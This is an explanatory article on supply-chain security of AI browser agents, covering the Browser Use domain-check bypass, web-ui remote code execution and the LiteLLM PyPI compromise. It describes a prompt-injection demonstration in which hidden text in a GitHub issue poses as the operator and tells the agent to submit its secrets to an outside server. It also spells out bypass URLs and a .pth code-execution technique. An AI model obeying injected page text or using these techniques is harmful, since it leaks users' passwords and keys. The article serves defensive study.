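# Supply-chain security of AI agents: verifying browser-automation libraries and model weights

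## What an AI agent depends on and what a source-code audit reads

A browser agent is a program that carries out tasks on the web for a person, such as finding a free driving-test appointment, filling in the form and booking it. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text, chooses each step, and ordinary software performs that step in a web browser. The person who runs the agent writes very little of this software. Most of it consists of dependencies, which are components that someone else made and the agent needs in order to run. Supply-chain security deals with whether those components are the ones their makers meant to deliver, and with what happens when one is faulty or malicious.

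The usual way to gain confidence in a program is a source-code audit, in which specialists read the code looking for mistakes and harmful instructions. Audits of agents are worth paying for, but they cover much less of what ends up running than most people would guess. Looking at the parts of one agent helps explain why.

### How a browser agent works

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system, built on a language model, that takes in its surroundings, tracks its state over many turns, plans and executes sequences of actions, and changes its environment through external tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the same activity into five repeating stages: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn.

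The loop can be quite simple. Browser Use is an open-source library for building browser agents, and the company behind it is Browser Use Inc., according to the AI Agent Index's *Browser Use*. *browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026) describes the version of 22 November 2026. The user states a task in ordinary words, and the model answers with a few lines of Python, for instance to open an address and click on a numbered element of the page. The library runs those lines in a Python session that stays open for the whole task, and the commands reach the browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface for controlling Chrome from outside. The output goes back to the model, which keeps writing code this way until it calls a function named "finish".

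The model's output is program code that runs on the machine hosting the agent. A model that misbehaves can therefore do roughly what a programmer using that machine could do.

### One agent, layer by layer

By default, Browser Use 1.0.8 calls a model on the company's servers and controls a browser in the company's cloud. The user cannot inspect the machines that run these two layers. The example below uses the local options instead, so every component is a file on the user's disk.

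| Layer | Example | Who makes it | Form in which it arrives | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | A short script with the task and the passwords | The user | The user's own text | Yes |
| Agent library | browser-use 1.0.8 | Browser Use Inc. | Python package | Yes |
| Library that passes requests to the model | pydantic-ai-slim 2.66.0 | Pydantic, a software company | Python package | Yes |
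| Browser driver | browser-harness 0.1.13 | Browser Use Inc. | Python package, which browser-use brings in | Yes |
| Browser program | Chromium | The Chromium project, with Google in the lead | Compiled program of a few hundred megabytes | The source is public; the delivered file is machine code |
| Model server | vLLM, which loads a model and answers requests | An open-source project | Python package with compiled parts | In part |
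| Weights file | BU-30B-A3B-Preview | Browser Use Inc. | Tens of gigabytes of numbers | No |

The table leaves out most of the packages. Browser Use 1.0.8 has ten direct dependencies, and several of those have dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies. Users don't choose these and often don't know their names. For example, the browser driver, Browser Use's *browser-harness 0.1.14* (2026), lists four dependencies, including pillow, which handles images, and websockets, which keeps a connection to the browser open.

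That list belongs to a driver release two days newer than browser-use 1.0.8, and the two are incompatible. The newer driver requires exactly pillow 13.0.0, while browser-use 1.0.8 requires exactly pillow 12.3.0 and the older driver. Because dependencies can change within days, a dependency tree diagram needs a date.

The browser itself is usually installed separately. Browser Use 1.0.8 can drive a copy of Chrome, Chromium or Edge that is already on the machine. People often get one through Playwright, Microsoft's library for automating browsers. Playwright's *Browsers* explains that a separate command downloads the browser, by default from Microsoft's servers, and that an installed Chromium takes about 281 megabytes. Chromium's source code is public, but the installed program consists of compiled machine instructions. Ordinary packages can also contain compiled programs. Browser Use's companion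 package, *browser-use-core*, includes one of 22 to 27 megabytes for each type of computer.

The model weights at the bottom of the table are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine what a model outputs. A checkpoint is one saved version of the weights, distributed as one or more files. Browser Use's *Our First Open-Source LLM* introduces BU-30B-A3B-Preview, a checkpoint with 30 billion of these numbers. At two bytes per number, a common format, it takes up about 60 gigabytes. Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, includes a computer-use checkpoint of about 807 gigabytes. Anyone can open these files and look at the numbers, but nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do on a particular web page. Reading them would therefore not reveal a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a certain input is present.

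Model checkpoints can also depend on other checkpoints and on code. HyperAccel's *Qwen3-30B-A3B FP8-OC* is a compressed version of a Qwen checkpoint, and its page lists the exact revision it was made from. It runs only with HyperAccel's own vLLM plugin, so anyone who uses it depends on both the original checkpoint and the plugin.

### From a project's source to a file on the disk

Python programmers mostly get their dependencies from PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. Both are package registries, public services from which users install packages by name. A project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, are the people who may change or publish it. They keep the source code in a repository, where anyone can read it, but users install the published package, which the maintainers upload to the registry.

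The installed package need not match the repository. Even a single version can come as two different files. Browser Use offered version 0.10.0rc1 as a source archive of 435.0 kilobytes and a built package of 522.5 kilobytes. The difference is not suspicious, since packaging a program for installation adds and removes files. But someone who has read the repository has read neither file, and an ordinary installation does not compare them. This gap mattered for LiteLLM, another library that passes requests to models, when its source was clean but a package under its name was harmful.

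Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version. Browser Use has changed its advice on pinning. In October 2025 it put the comment "We ship every day - use the latest version!" above its install command. By November 2026 Zunic was telling users to name the exact version and never accept a newer one automatically, because a pin keeps a bad release of the library or of a dependency from reaching them. This is true for the ten direct dependencies, since browser-use 1.0.8 pins each of them exactly. It is true for indirect dependencies only if every package is equally strict, and most Python libraries accept a range of versions. A lock file pins the indirect dependencies too, by listing the exact version of every package in the whole tree. However, a user who stays on one version also keeps its flaws.

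A file can change while its version number stays the same, so stricter pinning uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if any byte does. According to pip's *Secure installs*, pip, the standard Python installer, does not check by default whether a file was tampered with on its way to the user, and installing a package can run arbitrary code from it. Users can set pip to reject any file whose hash differs from the one they recorded, and can separately set it to reject source archives. The hash requirement applies to every package or to none. pip's *Repeatable Installs* lists the threats that hashes address: a compromise of PyPI, a compromise of the encrypted connection, and a file that changes without a new version number. Hash checking does not detect a file that was already harmful when the user recorded its hash.

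A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key or identity approved a certain file. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced the file. For browser-use-core 0.13.1, PyPI displays an attestation that names the repository, the exact source revision and the automated workflow that published the package. According to PyPI, users can use such a statement to verify that the upload came through a particular workflow and not from, say, someone with a copied password-like token. Someone still has to read the source at that revision to judge whether it is any good.

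Any of these files may contain a vulnerability or be part of a malicious release. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can use, such as a past error in Browser Use's check on which sites an agent may visit. A malicious release is a published package to which an attacker has added harmful code. Updating quickly fixes vulnerabilities, but it is also the fastest way to install a malicious release.

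Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the established routine for handling vulnerabilities. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes an advisory once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The advisory names the flaw, the affected versions and the fixed version, and usually includes a CVE identifier, a public number that everyone can use to refer to the same flaw.

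### What an audit can settle

Reading source code works for finding unknown flaws. An auditor who traces a web address through a program can find an incorrect comparison, possibly before any attacker does, and the repair protects everyone who installs the fixed version. A scanner that compares version numbers with a list of known flaws would miss the error because it is not on the list yet. In *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) match detection methods to the parts of an agent. For unknown flaws in the code of an agent's tools, they choose analysis of what the code means, because no fixed rule can express such flaws.

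The same report also says that source code generally does not show whether someone has left a server open to the internet, or whether a stranger can talk the agent into revealing its instructions. A tester has to talk to the agent to check the latter.

Even in readable code, the links that matter may be hard to trace. *AgentFlow* (2026) maps how prompts, memory and tools connect inside an agent program. It explains that this is difficult because frameworks express these links differently, many links are implicit, and what the program does depends partly on the model's output, which varies from run to run. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) adds that wrappers, plugins, functions registered while the program runs, and tools on remote servers may hide the links. Automated analysis of this kind should improve audits, but it still starts from the source text.

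The case against relying on an audit alone goes in four steps, and none of them assumes that the auditor did poor work.

A source-code audit examines one version of one codebase. Browser Use released version 1.0.0 on 10 November 2026 and version 1.0.8 on 22 November. An audit of 1.0.0 that took those twelve days would have been eight releases behind when it was finished.

An audit of "the agent" might cover only the first one or two rows of the table, but the agent runs a much larger set of files. The rest come from registries and download servers, and some arrive after the audit. For example, each version of Playwright needs particular browser versions, so updating the library can mean downloading a browser that was not installed at the time of the audit.

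Some of the files an AI agent depends on, including the Chromium binary and the model weights, can't be read as text. An auditor can read Chromium's source code instead and ask for evidence that the binary was built from it. Model weights have no comparable source. Even if a company publishes the training data and code, which show how the weights were produced, a reader can't predict from them how the model will respond to a given web page.

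The components usually run with the same permissions. Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser. According to its threat model, quoted in NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet*, all code that Node.js runs, including every package from npm, "inherits all the privileges of the execution user". Harmful behavior by an installed package therefore does not count as a vulnerability in Node.js. The Node.js security guide does list malicious packages as a threat, but whoever installs a package is responsible for dealing with that threat. Python does not isolate packages in the same process from one another either.

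This last step is the most damaging for a browser agent, because the agent often holds passwords, keys for paid services and a browser in which its user is already logged in. Browser Use has a feature that replaces a password with a placeholder in the model's input. Zunic warns that this feature is not a sandbox, which would limit what a program can reach, so Python code that the model writes can still read the real password. A harmful image-handling package in the same process could also read it without breaking into anything, however well the user's own script is written.

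That step does not always hold, because an operator can run the agent in a container (a walled-off environment on the same computer) or on a separate virtual machine, and can give it an account with few rights. Zunic recommends a container or virtual machine for untrusted tasks. The weights are also a partial exception. They are numbers in a file that act only through the model's output, so the damage they can do depends on what the surrounding software lets that output do.

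Chu's survey formalizes the general point. It divides an agent into seven layers and offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theorem assumes the layers are cleanly separated, but real packages can span several of them, so I would not treat it as a measurement. It still describes well enough an auditor who reads the Python and never opens the weights file.

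### How small risks add up

A made-up example shows why the number of components matters. Suppose an agent has 200 of them, and each has a 0.1% chance that an attacker compromises it within a year. The chance that a given component gets through the year is 0.999. If the components are independent of each other, the chance that all of them do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, about 0.82. The chance that at least one fails is the remainder:

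1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

Both inputs are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. With a chance of 0.01% per component, the total falls to about 2%, and with 1% it rises to about 87%. The 18% is therefore not an estimate for any real agent.

The calculation is more useful for comparing measures. An audit that eliminated the risk of attackers compromising one component would lower the total risk from 18.14% to 18.05%, though it might also remove ordinary flaws, which the calculation ignores. Reducing the number of components to 50 would lower the total further, to a little under 5%.

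The weakest assumption is that components are compromised independently. Components that share a maintainer, a build tool or a stolen credential can be compromised together. Suppose the 200 components form 20 groups of ten, each group depends on a single password, and each password has the same 0.1% chance of theft. The chance of at least one compromise in a year drops to about 2%, but each theft compromises ten components, so the average number of compromised components stays at 0.2 a year. Sharing a password can also raise that average, because attackers have more reason to steal a password that opens ten projects.

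### Dependencies that arrive while the agent runs

The dependencies described so far were on disk or on a list before the agent started. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this ordinary supply chain, which developers can list and check before deployment, with the one that an agent assembles as it works. In its example, an AI agent has to book a flight and a hotel for a conference in Berlin. It searches the web and finds a blog post that promises a corporate discount through an outside service, then downloads and runs a Python library that the post recommends. The library was not in any lock file, and no auditor could have read it beforehand because no one knew the agent would use it.

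An agent may look for a package that does not exist, because language models sometimes make up plausible names. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these names are predictable and recur across models, so an attacker can register one in advance. The agent may also pick a good tool that has a harmful transitive dependency, which can run its code during installation, before the agent uses the tool. The paper also counts web pages as transitive dependencies in a wider sense, because text on a page can change what the agent does next.

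Browser Use shows a milder version of this in normal operation. When its browser driver lacks a function that a task requires, such as file upload, the agent writes the function and saves it in its workspace for later use. The driver's source directory stays protected. This may well make the driver better with each task, as Browser Use says, but it also means that two users who installed identical files will have different code after a month.

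The survey by Yang and colleagues supports its claim that nobody can list such dependencies in advance with logic more than experiment. The claim applies to an agent that is free to install any package. An operator can make the list finite again by blocking installation or limiting the agent to a registry of approved packages, but the agent will then fail at some tasks it could have finished with a tool it found while working.

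## Browser Use: a flaw in the check on which sites an agent may visit

In the spring of 2025, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, two of whom work at the security company ARIMLABS, found a serious mistake in Browser Use by reading its source code. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025), they explain that they chose the library because its code is public and because it led the field, completing 89.1% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test on live websites. They expected their findings to matter also for commercial agents of similar design, whose code outsiders cannot read.

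### How the check handled an address

Someone who runs a browser agent may want to confine it to a few sites. An agent that books driving tests, for example, does not need to open a company's payroll server. Browser Use lets the user list the permitted sites, such as example.com, in a setting called `allowed_domains`. Before the agent opens an address, the library compares it with the list and blocks it if nothing matches.

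The comparison is harder than it looks because a web address can contain more than a site name. The part after the two slashes may begin with a user name and a password, separated by a colon and followed by an @ sign. Then comes the host, which is the machine to contact, and after it there may be another colon and a port number, which selects one service on that machine. A colon can therefore appear in two places. The code in version 0.1.44 only allowed for the second one. It worked like this:

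1. If the list is empty, allow every address.
2. Take the part of the address between the two slashes and the next slash, and put it in lower case.
3. If that part contains a colon, keep only the text before the first colon. This was meant to remove the port number.
4. Allow the address if the remaining text equals an entry on the list, or ends with a dot and an entry.

In the researchers' example, the list contains only example.com and the agent receives the address `https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080`. Step 2 leaves `example.com:pass@localhost:8080`, and step 3 shortens this to `example.com`, which is on the list, so the library allows the visit. The browser, however, treats everything before the @ sign as login details, with "example.com" as the user name and "pass" as the password, and connects to port 8080 on localhost.

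Localhost is the name a computer uses for itself. Programs that listen there often require no password, since their owners assume only other programs on the same machine can reach them. An attacker elsewhere on the internet can't connect to them directly, but the agent's browser can. The attacker could also replace localhost with the address of their own server.

Following the same four steps by hand for some other addresses shows how narrow the mistake was.

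| Address | Text compared with the list | Host the browser contacts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://shop.example.com` | `shop.example.com` | shop.example.com | Allowed, correctly |
| `https://example.com:8080` | `example.com` | example.com | Allowed, correctly |
| `https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080` | `example.com` | localhost | Allowed, wrongly |
| `https://example.com@localhost` | `example.com@localhost` | localhost | Refused, correctly |
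| `https://user:password@example.com` | `user` | example.com | Refused, wrongly |

The trick works only if a colon comes directly after the decoy name. A tester who tried the @ sign without a password would have seen the URL refused and might well have concluded that the check was sound. Someone who reads the line of code that splits the text at the first colon is more likely to ask what else a colon can mean in a URL.

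The contributor pirate (2025) fixed the flaw with a small change that made the library compare only the actual host name, which Python's own address parser can return separately from the login details and the port. The change included automated tests for addresses of this kind, which should fail if a later edit reintroduces the mistake. The flaw is now known as CVE-2025-47241. Its finders rated it critical, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) rates it medium.

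Version 0.1.45, released on 3 May 2025, fixes the flaw. Zunic's published release list skips from 0.1.43 to 0.1.45. OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, also lists 0.1.43 as the last affected package, although its affected range covers everything up to 0.1.44. The researchers may have read a version from the repository that most users never received as a package. This makes little difference, because OSV counts all earlier versions as affected too.

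### Getting the agent to open the address

An attacker still has to make the agent open the prepared address. The obvious way is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. This can work because the model receives the user's task and the page's text together, and nothing reliably separates instructions from content.

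Mudryi and colleagues demonstrated prompt injection on a Browser Use agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave the agent an invented user name and password and the harmless-looking task of opening one of their GitHub repositories and reading its issues (the messages in which users report problems). One issue contained text written to look like a message from the agent's operator, telling the agent to forget its task, go to a server run by ARIMLABS, and submit every secret it could find in its instructions.

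Browser Use shows the model a placeholder instead of the password, but this did not protect the password here because the library puts the real value back when it carries out the model's action. A model that types the placeholder into an attacker's form hands over the password without having seen it. The researchers found no sign that the library linked this replacement to the list of allowed domains. Zunic documents a way to tie a password to one domain in current versions, so that the agent's typing function will enter it only there.

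The demonstration establishes less than the paper's summary suggests. The published code sets no list of allowed domains, so the agent could visit any site without the bypass. The paper describes the two flaws as parts of one attack but demonstrates them separately. To combine them against an agent confined to github.com, the hidden text would have to contain an address that starts with `github.com:x@` and continues with the attacker's server. The old check would always have allowed that address. It is much less certain that the model would follow the hidden text. The paper tests only one model and reports neither a success rate nor the number of attempts.

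The researchers partly blame the order of the text. Browser Use put the page's content at the end of the model's input, and earlier research had found that models pay more attention to the beginning and end. The order may be a cause, but the researchers did not test any other, so their experiment doesn't show that it is.

Two ARIMLABS consultants later described a more dramatic incident in a TechRadar opinion piece, *The security debt of browsing AI agents*. They say a customer's agent leaked the chief technology officer's credentials during a security exercise because of a single malicious element on an internal GitHub page. They give no details that would let anyone check this. They also attribute the domain flaw to look-alike letters, which does not fit the published code, since it compares letters exactly.

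If the list had contained only github.com, a correct check would have stopped the demonstrated leak, but not a leak within GitHub itself. For example, hidden text could tell an agent logged in to GitHub to post the password there as a public comment.

### Which projects inherited the flaw

Developers who build products on Browser Use normally call the library's functions rather than rewriting them, so the faulty check ran in every product that used it, however carefully the developer had written the rest. Auditors reading only the product's own code would have seen `allowed_domains` set to a sensible list and found nothing wrong. The fix reached a product only when its developer or operator installed version 0.1.45 or later.

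It is unclear how many projects the flaw affected. A post on the discussion site Hacker News, *More than 1,500 AI projects are now vulnerable to a silent exploit* (mykytamudryi, 2025), described Browser Use as a dependency of more than 1,500 AI projects but did not explain how they were counted. The username matches the paper's first author. The number may come from GitHub's count of repositories that list a package as a dependency, but that is a guess, and such a count would include abandoned experiments and student projects.

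Even if the number is right, it measures how many projects used the library, not how many were exposed to this flaw. A project was exposed only if it ran a version older than 0.1.45 and relied on the list to keep its agent away from other sites. The list is empty by default, which allows every site, so a project that never set one had no restriction to bypass and was already open to the same harmful addresses. OSV accordingly limits the impact to users who relied on the function for security. An attacker also needed a way to get an address to the agent, and network settings that blocked unwanted connections gave a project further protection.

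The people most affected were those who had restricted their agents. The Hacker News post obscures this by claiming that the CVE lets an attacker take over an agent just by getting it to visit a malicious page. That describes prompt injection, but in the paper's table of findings, only the domain bypass has a CVE identifier.

One project that inherited the flaw was Browser Use's own web-ui, a separate program that lets people set up and start agents from a page with forms and buttons. Browser Use's *browser-use/web-ui v1.7* announced a release built to work with version 0.1.40 of the library, which had the faulty check. But web-ui's default settings, as a security researcher reproduced them, included no list of allowed domains, so by the test above an ordinary installation was not exposed to the flaw.

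### New flaws in later versions

Browser Use published about 80 releases between version 0.1.45 and version 0.12.7, which came out on 19 May 2026. According to the security company Aikido, 0.12.7 fixed a group of flaws present since 0.7.0, released in August 2025. If that range is correct, the ARIMLABS researchers could not have found these flaws, because the affected versions came out after their research. Aikido's *browser-use is vulnerable to Path Traversal* describes five problems, three of which concern what an agent may reach or who may control it.

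The newer flaw most like the 2025 one was in an option that blocks numerical internet addresses. Localhost, for example, has the address 127.0.0.1, but browsers also accept it written as a single number, 2130706433. The option failed to recognize some of these alternative forms, so the check and the browser again interpreted the same text differently. GitLab files the 2025 flaw under a general type of weakness, deciding on access from an address that is not in its standard form, which also describes the newer flaw. Tests for misplaced login details would not have caught the newer flaw. Version 0.12.7 converts addresses to one standard form before deciding whether to block them.

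Another flaw was outside the comparison function. Browser Use offers its functions to other AI programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. One of the tools it provides, intended for retrying a task with a Browser Use agent, could switch off the configured list of domains without warning. An auditor who read only the comparison function would have missed this.

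The third flaw, unrelated to web addresses, was in the command-line version of Browser Use. It keeps a background process running that accepts commands through a local socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine. The process did not check who was connecting, so any local program that could reach the socket could send it Python code to run. This matters on a computer that several people share. The new version requires a secret token for each session.

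The remaining two flaws concerned files. A malicious website could name a downloaded file so that the agent saved it outside the download folder, and the upload function could send files from outside the agent's own folder. Aikido marks the whole entry as found before any CVE identifier was public, so a team that watched only for new CVE identifiers would have had no warning at that point.

The design around the check had also changed by version 1.0.8, which applies the list in several places. The library's own functions refuse forbidden addresses, and in most modes the browser itself blocks links and redirects to them. Zunic still calls the list "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox". An allowed page can load images and data from other sites, and because the model now writes Python, its code can open network connections that the list does not cover. A correct version of the function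 that ARIMLABS read in 2025, which decided whether an agent could open a page, would therefore control only some of the connections possible in 1.0.8.

### A separate way in through web-ui

Less than two weeks before the domain flaw became public, *Getting RCE on browser-use/web-ui AI Agent Instances* (Amiet, 2025) described a more direct attack on web-ui. The attack allows remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine. Amiet, a researcher at Kudelski Security, noticed that web-ui saved its settings with pickle, a Python file format that can include instructions to run when a program loads the file. Anyone who could open the web-ui page could upload a settings file containing their own code, and the server would run it. Amiet's example sends the attacker the server's environment variables, where web-ui keeps the access keys for paid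 models.

Web-ui had no login, and a search engine for connected devices showed a few dozen installations on the public internet, where Amiet had assumed there would be none. He then worked out an attack on private installations. Web-ui started Chromium with several protections off, including the rule that stops one site's page from controlling another's. An attacker could therefore publish a page that opened web-ui in a frame at its usual localhost address, uploaded the harmful file and pressed the button to load it. The agent only had to follow a link to that page, perhaps from a forum where it was looking for an answer, and the model did not have to obey any hidden instructions there.

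Browser Use fixed the pickle flaw in web-ui 1.7 at the end of March 2025, after Amiet's private reports had gone unanswered. An audit of the library could not have found the flaw, because the faulty line was in a different project. But the weakened browser protections were also a default in the library. Aikido's *browser-use is vulnerable to Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key* (2025) treats that default as a vulnerability in its own right and lists 0.1.41 as the fixed version.

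The setting also shows how much an audit's findings depend on what the auditor is looking for. The advisory on the domain flaw, which OSV reproduces, quotes the library's configuration at length. The quoted code includes `disable_security: bool = True`, the setting that turns those protections off, a few lines above the list of allowed domains, but the advisory doesn't comment on it. The code may come from a version older than 0.1.44, given Aikido's date for the fix, but people looking for security flaws still had the line in front of them. They were tracing how a function handled an address, and this line was not involved.

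Something similar happened with web-ui's settings file. Amiet's article was about code execution, and he recommended replacing pickle with a format such as JSON, which addresses that problem well because it stores data without instructions. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-82640* (2026) recorded that web-ui versions 2.0.0 to 3.0.0 wrote the access keys for model providers to JSON files, unencrypted and under predictable names. The settings Amiet printed in 2025 already contained a field for such a key.

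A second notice from the same day, OSV's *CVE-2026-82637* (2026), concerns the folders where web-ui saves recordings and downloads. The program did not check the locations it received, so a stranger could create folders anywhere the program had permission to write. The page still had no login, more than a year after Amiet had pointed out what the lack of one made possible.

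## LiteLLM: a harmful package published from a project whose source was clean

The flaws in Browser Use were in its public source code, and the ARIMLABS researchers found the ones they reported by reading it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of another library, LiteLLM, to PyPI. The malicious code appeared nowhere in the project's published source, but people and build systems that requested the newest version received it.

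### Why agents had LiteLLM installed

Companies that sell access to language models each have their own format for requests and answers, so a developer who wants to try several models would have to write new connecting code for each company. LiteLLM translates between these formats. According to its documentation, a program can use it to call more than 100 models in OpenAI's format. An organization can also run LiteLLM as a proxy, a server through which all its programs send their requests.

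LiteLLM needs an access key for each provider it forwards requests to, so a company with accounts at six providers keeps six keys in or near LiteLLM. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that an attacker who gets in can take them all. Anyone with a key can use the paid service at the owner's expense.

Agent frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made parts for building agents, used LiteLLM because it let their developers offer users a choice of models without writing code for every provider. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* names CrewAI, DSPy, OpenHands and Browser Use among the projects that brought it in as a transitive dependency. Browser Use 1.0.8 uses pydantic-ai-slim instead, but users' keys still have to go through some package, so the change mainly affects which project users have to trust with them.

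LiteLLM remains popular. pepy.tech's download statistics page, *litellm* (2026), shows about 97 million downloads in 30 days as of November 2026, including downloads by automated systems.

### How the attackers got the publishing token

Trivy is an open-source program from the company Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran it in its build pipeline, the series of automatic steps that tests changes to a program and prepares new releases. The scanner was there to make LiteLLM safer, but it was also a dependency, and it ran in the same place as the project's most valuable passwords. The attack went like this:

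1. On 19 March, a group that researchers call TeamPCP tampered with Trivy. The attackers rewrote the tags by which other projects select a version of Trivy's GitHub component, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains, so that existing tags now delivered a malicious release.
2. LiteLLM's pipeline downloaded Trivy without naming a version and ran the altered scanner.
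3. The scanner copied the pipeline's environment variables, which are settings that programs running there can read. One of them held LiteLLM's PyPI token, a long-lived password for uploading packages.
4. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7. They uploaded 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

PyPI accepted both files because the token was valid.

Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the theft to three weaknesses in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). All stages of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read passwords it didn't need. The passwords were permanent, and nobody had pinned Trivy. Fixing just one of these weaknesses might have prevented the theft. For example, a scanner running in its own environment would have had no access to the publishing token. However, a project that had pinned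 Trivy's GitHub component to a tag could still have received the malicious release, because the attackers moved the tags. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) therefore advises maintainers to pin the exact source revision by its hash.

Part of this account is still inference. LiteLLM says only that it believes the theft began with Trivy, and an outside investigation, BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, notes that nobody has confirmed the exact machine or session. Snyk says the theft happened on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running build pipelines, while Dholakia and Jaff say everything ran on a competing service, CircleCI. Dholakia and Jaff are better placed to know, and the theft would have worked much the same way on either service.

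Three days after compromising LiteLLM, the attackers compromised telnyx, a Python package for telephony, according to Datadog Security Labs. PyPI describes a cycle in which harmful code steals publishing tokens from developers' machines and the attackers use those tokens to put harmful code into more packages. A flaw in Trivy's security harmed LiteLLM's users, most of whom had no need to install Trivy.

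### What the two versions did

A Python module is a file of code that a program loads by importing it. In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in the module that runs LiteLLM's proxy, so it ran only when a program imported that module. That version did not affect developers who used LiteLLM only as a library, according to *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI.

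Version 1.82.8 kept the altered module and added a file named `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes .pth files every time it starts. These files normally list additional folders that contain packages, but they can also contain a line of code, which Python runs before the user's program. The harmful code therefore ran whenever anyone started Python in an environment where 1.82.8 was installed, even for a program that did not use LiteLLM.

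This matters a lot to anyone who audits an agent. Suppose an agent calls its model directly, and LiteLLM is installed only because another package depends on it. An auditor could show that the agent never imports LiteLLM, which would have been reassuring with version 1.82.7 but irrelevant with 1.82.8.

FutureSearch and PyPI both report that the code ran during installation. This may not be true of every installation, because pip is a Python program and has already started by the time the .pth file arrives. Corgea (2026), a security company's analysis, more cautiously focuses on which machines started Python after the file was there. The distinction hardly matters for most victims, since people who install a Python package usually run Python soon afterwards.

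The attackers' .pth file started another Python process, which processed the same file and started another, so the number of processes grew exponentially. The attackers had overlooked this, and FutureSearch credits the bug with making the attack visible.

Both versions searched for much the same data. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists environment variables, database passwords, cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) adds cryptocurrency wallets and users' command histories. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to servers with misleading names, such as models.litellm.cloud, which did not belong to LiteLLM. It also tried to install a background service that could download more programs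 later, so the attackers might still have access after the package was removed.

For an AI agent, the environment variables are probably the worst loss, because developers often keep their model keys there, as web-ui's did.

### What an audit of the repository would have found

LiteLLM told users that they were not affected if they had installed the library from its GitHub repository, "which was not compromised". Dholakia and Jaff add that no malicious code reached main, the branch that holds the project's current source. Outside findings support the company's account. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that researchers at the security company Endor Labs found harmful code in the packages that was missing from the repository, and FutureSearch found no GitHub tag or release for either version.

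An auditor who read every line of the repository on the morning of 24 March would therefore have correctly concluded that it contained no password stealer, even though `pip install litellm` was installing one.

An auditor who examined the build pipeline as well as the program could have objected to the unpinned scanner or the permanent token. That would have been a warning about how LiteLLM made its releases, but it would not have revealed that version 1.82.8 was harmful.

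BoostSecurity Labs found that the attackers published the harmful LiteLLM package directly to PyPI, outside the normal release pipeline. It also searched LiteLLM's workflows, the files that define automatic steps on GitHub, for a well-known weakness and found nothing of meaningful impact. Some reports seem to contradict the claim that the source was clean. NetSPI, for instance, writes that the attackers took over a core maintainer's GitHub account and used the build pipeline to inject their code. The pipeline was involved, since the altered scanner is thought to have stolen the token there, but the GitHub component that the attackers are known to have altered belonged to Trivy.

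The attackers may well have controlled a maintainer's GitHub account too. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the owner's account closed the public warning as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. But an attacker can control an account without changing the main branch. Dholakia and Jaff's statement covers only that branch, so a malicious workflow on another branch, if there was one, would not contradict it.

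### Who received the malicious versions

Suppose two developers set up the same agent on new computers at 11:00 UTC on 24 March. The first lists the dependency as `litellm==1.80.0`, which accepts only that version, so pip installs 1.80.0 and nothing bad happens. The second lists it as `litellm>=1.80`, which accepts that version or any newer one, so pip installs the newest, 1.82.8, and the attackers get the developer's passwords. Fifteen minutes earlier, pip would have installed 1.82.7 for the second developer.

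A developer who had installed LiteLLM the day before would usually have kept the old version, because pip does not replace a package that already satisfies the version requirement unless told to upgrade. Build systems were at greater risk because many create a fresh environment for every run.

FutureSearch checked the rules in all 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency.

| Rule for LiteLLM | Example | Packages | Allowed a malicious version? |
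|---|---|---|---|
| None | `litellm` | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum only | `litellm>=1.80` | 1,388 | Yes |
| Upper limit too high to help | `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 383 | Yes |
| Upper limit below 1.82 | `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | 74 | No |
| One exact safe version | `litellm==1.80.0` | 209 | No |

The first three rows add up to 2,054 packages, or 88%. This is a share of packages, not users, so an abandoned experiment counts as much as a popular framework. The count also excludes packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package.

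A lock file made before the attack protected the project it belonged to, whatever range of LiteLLM versions the project accepted, but it didn't protect that project's users. If a library accepts any LiteLLM from 1.0 upward, people who install the library get the newest LiteLLM, even though the developer's computer still has the old one. LiteLLM's official container image stayed clean in March because its build used pinned dependencies.

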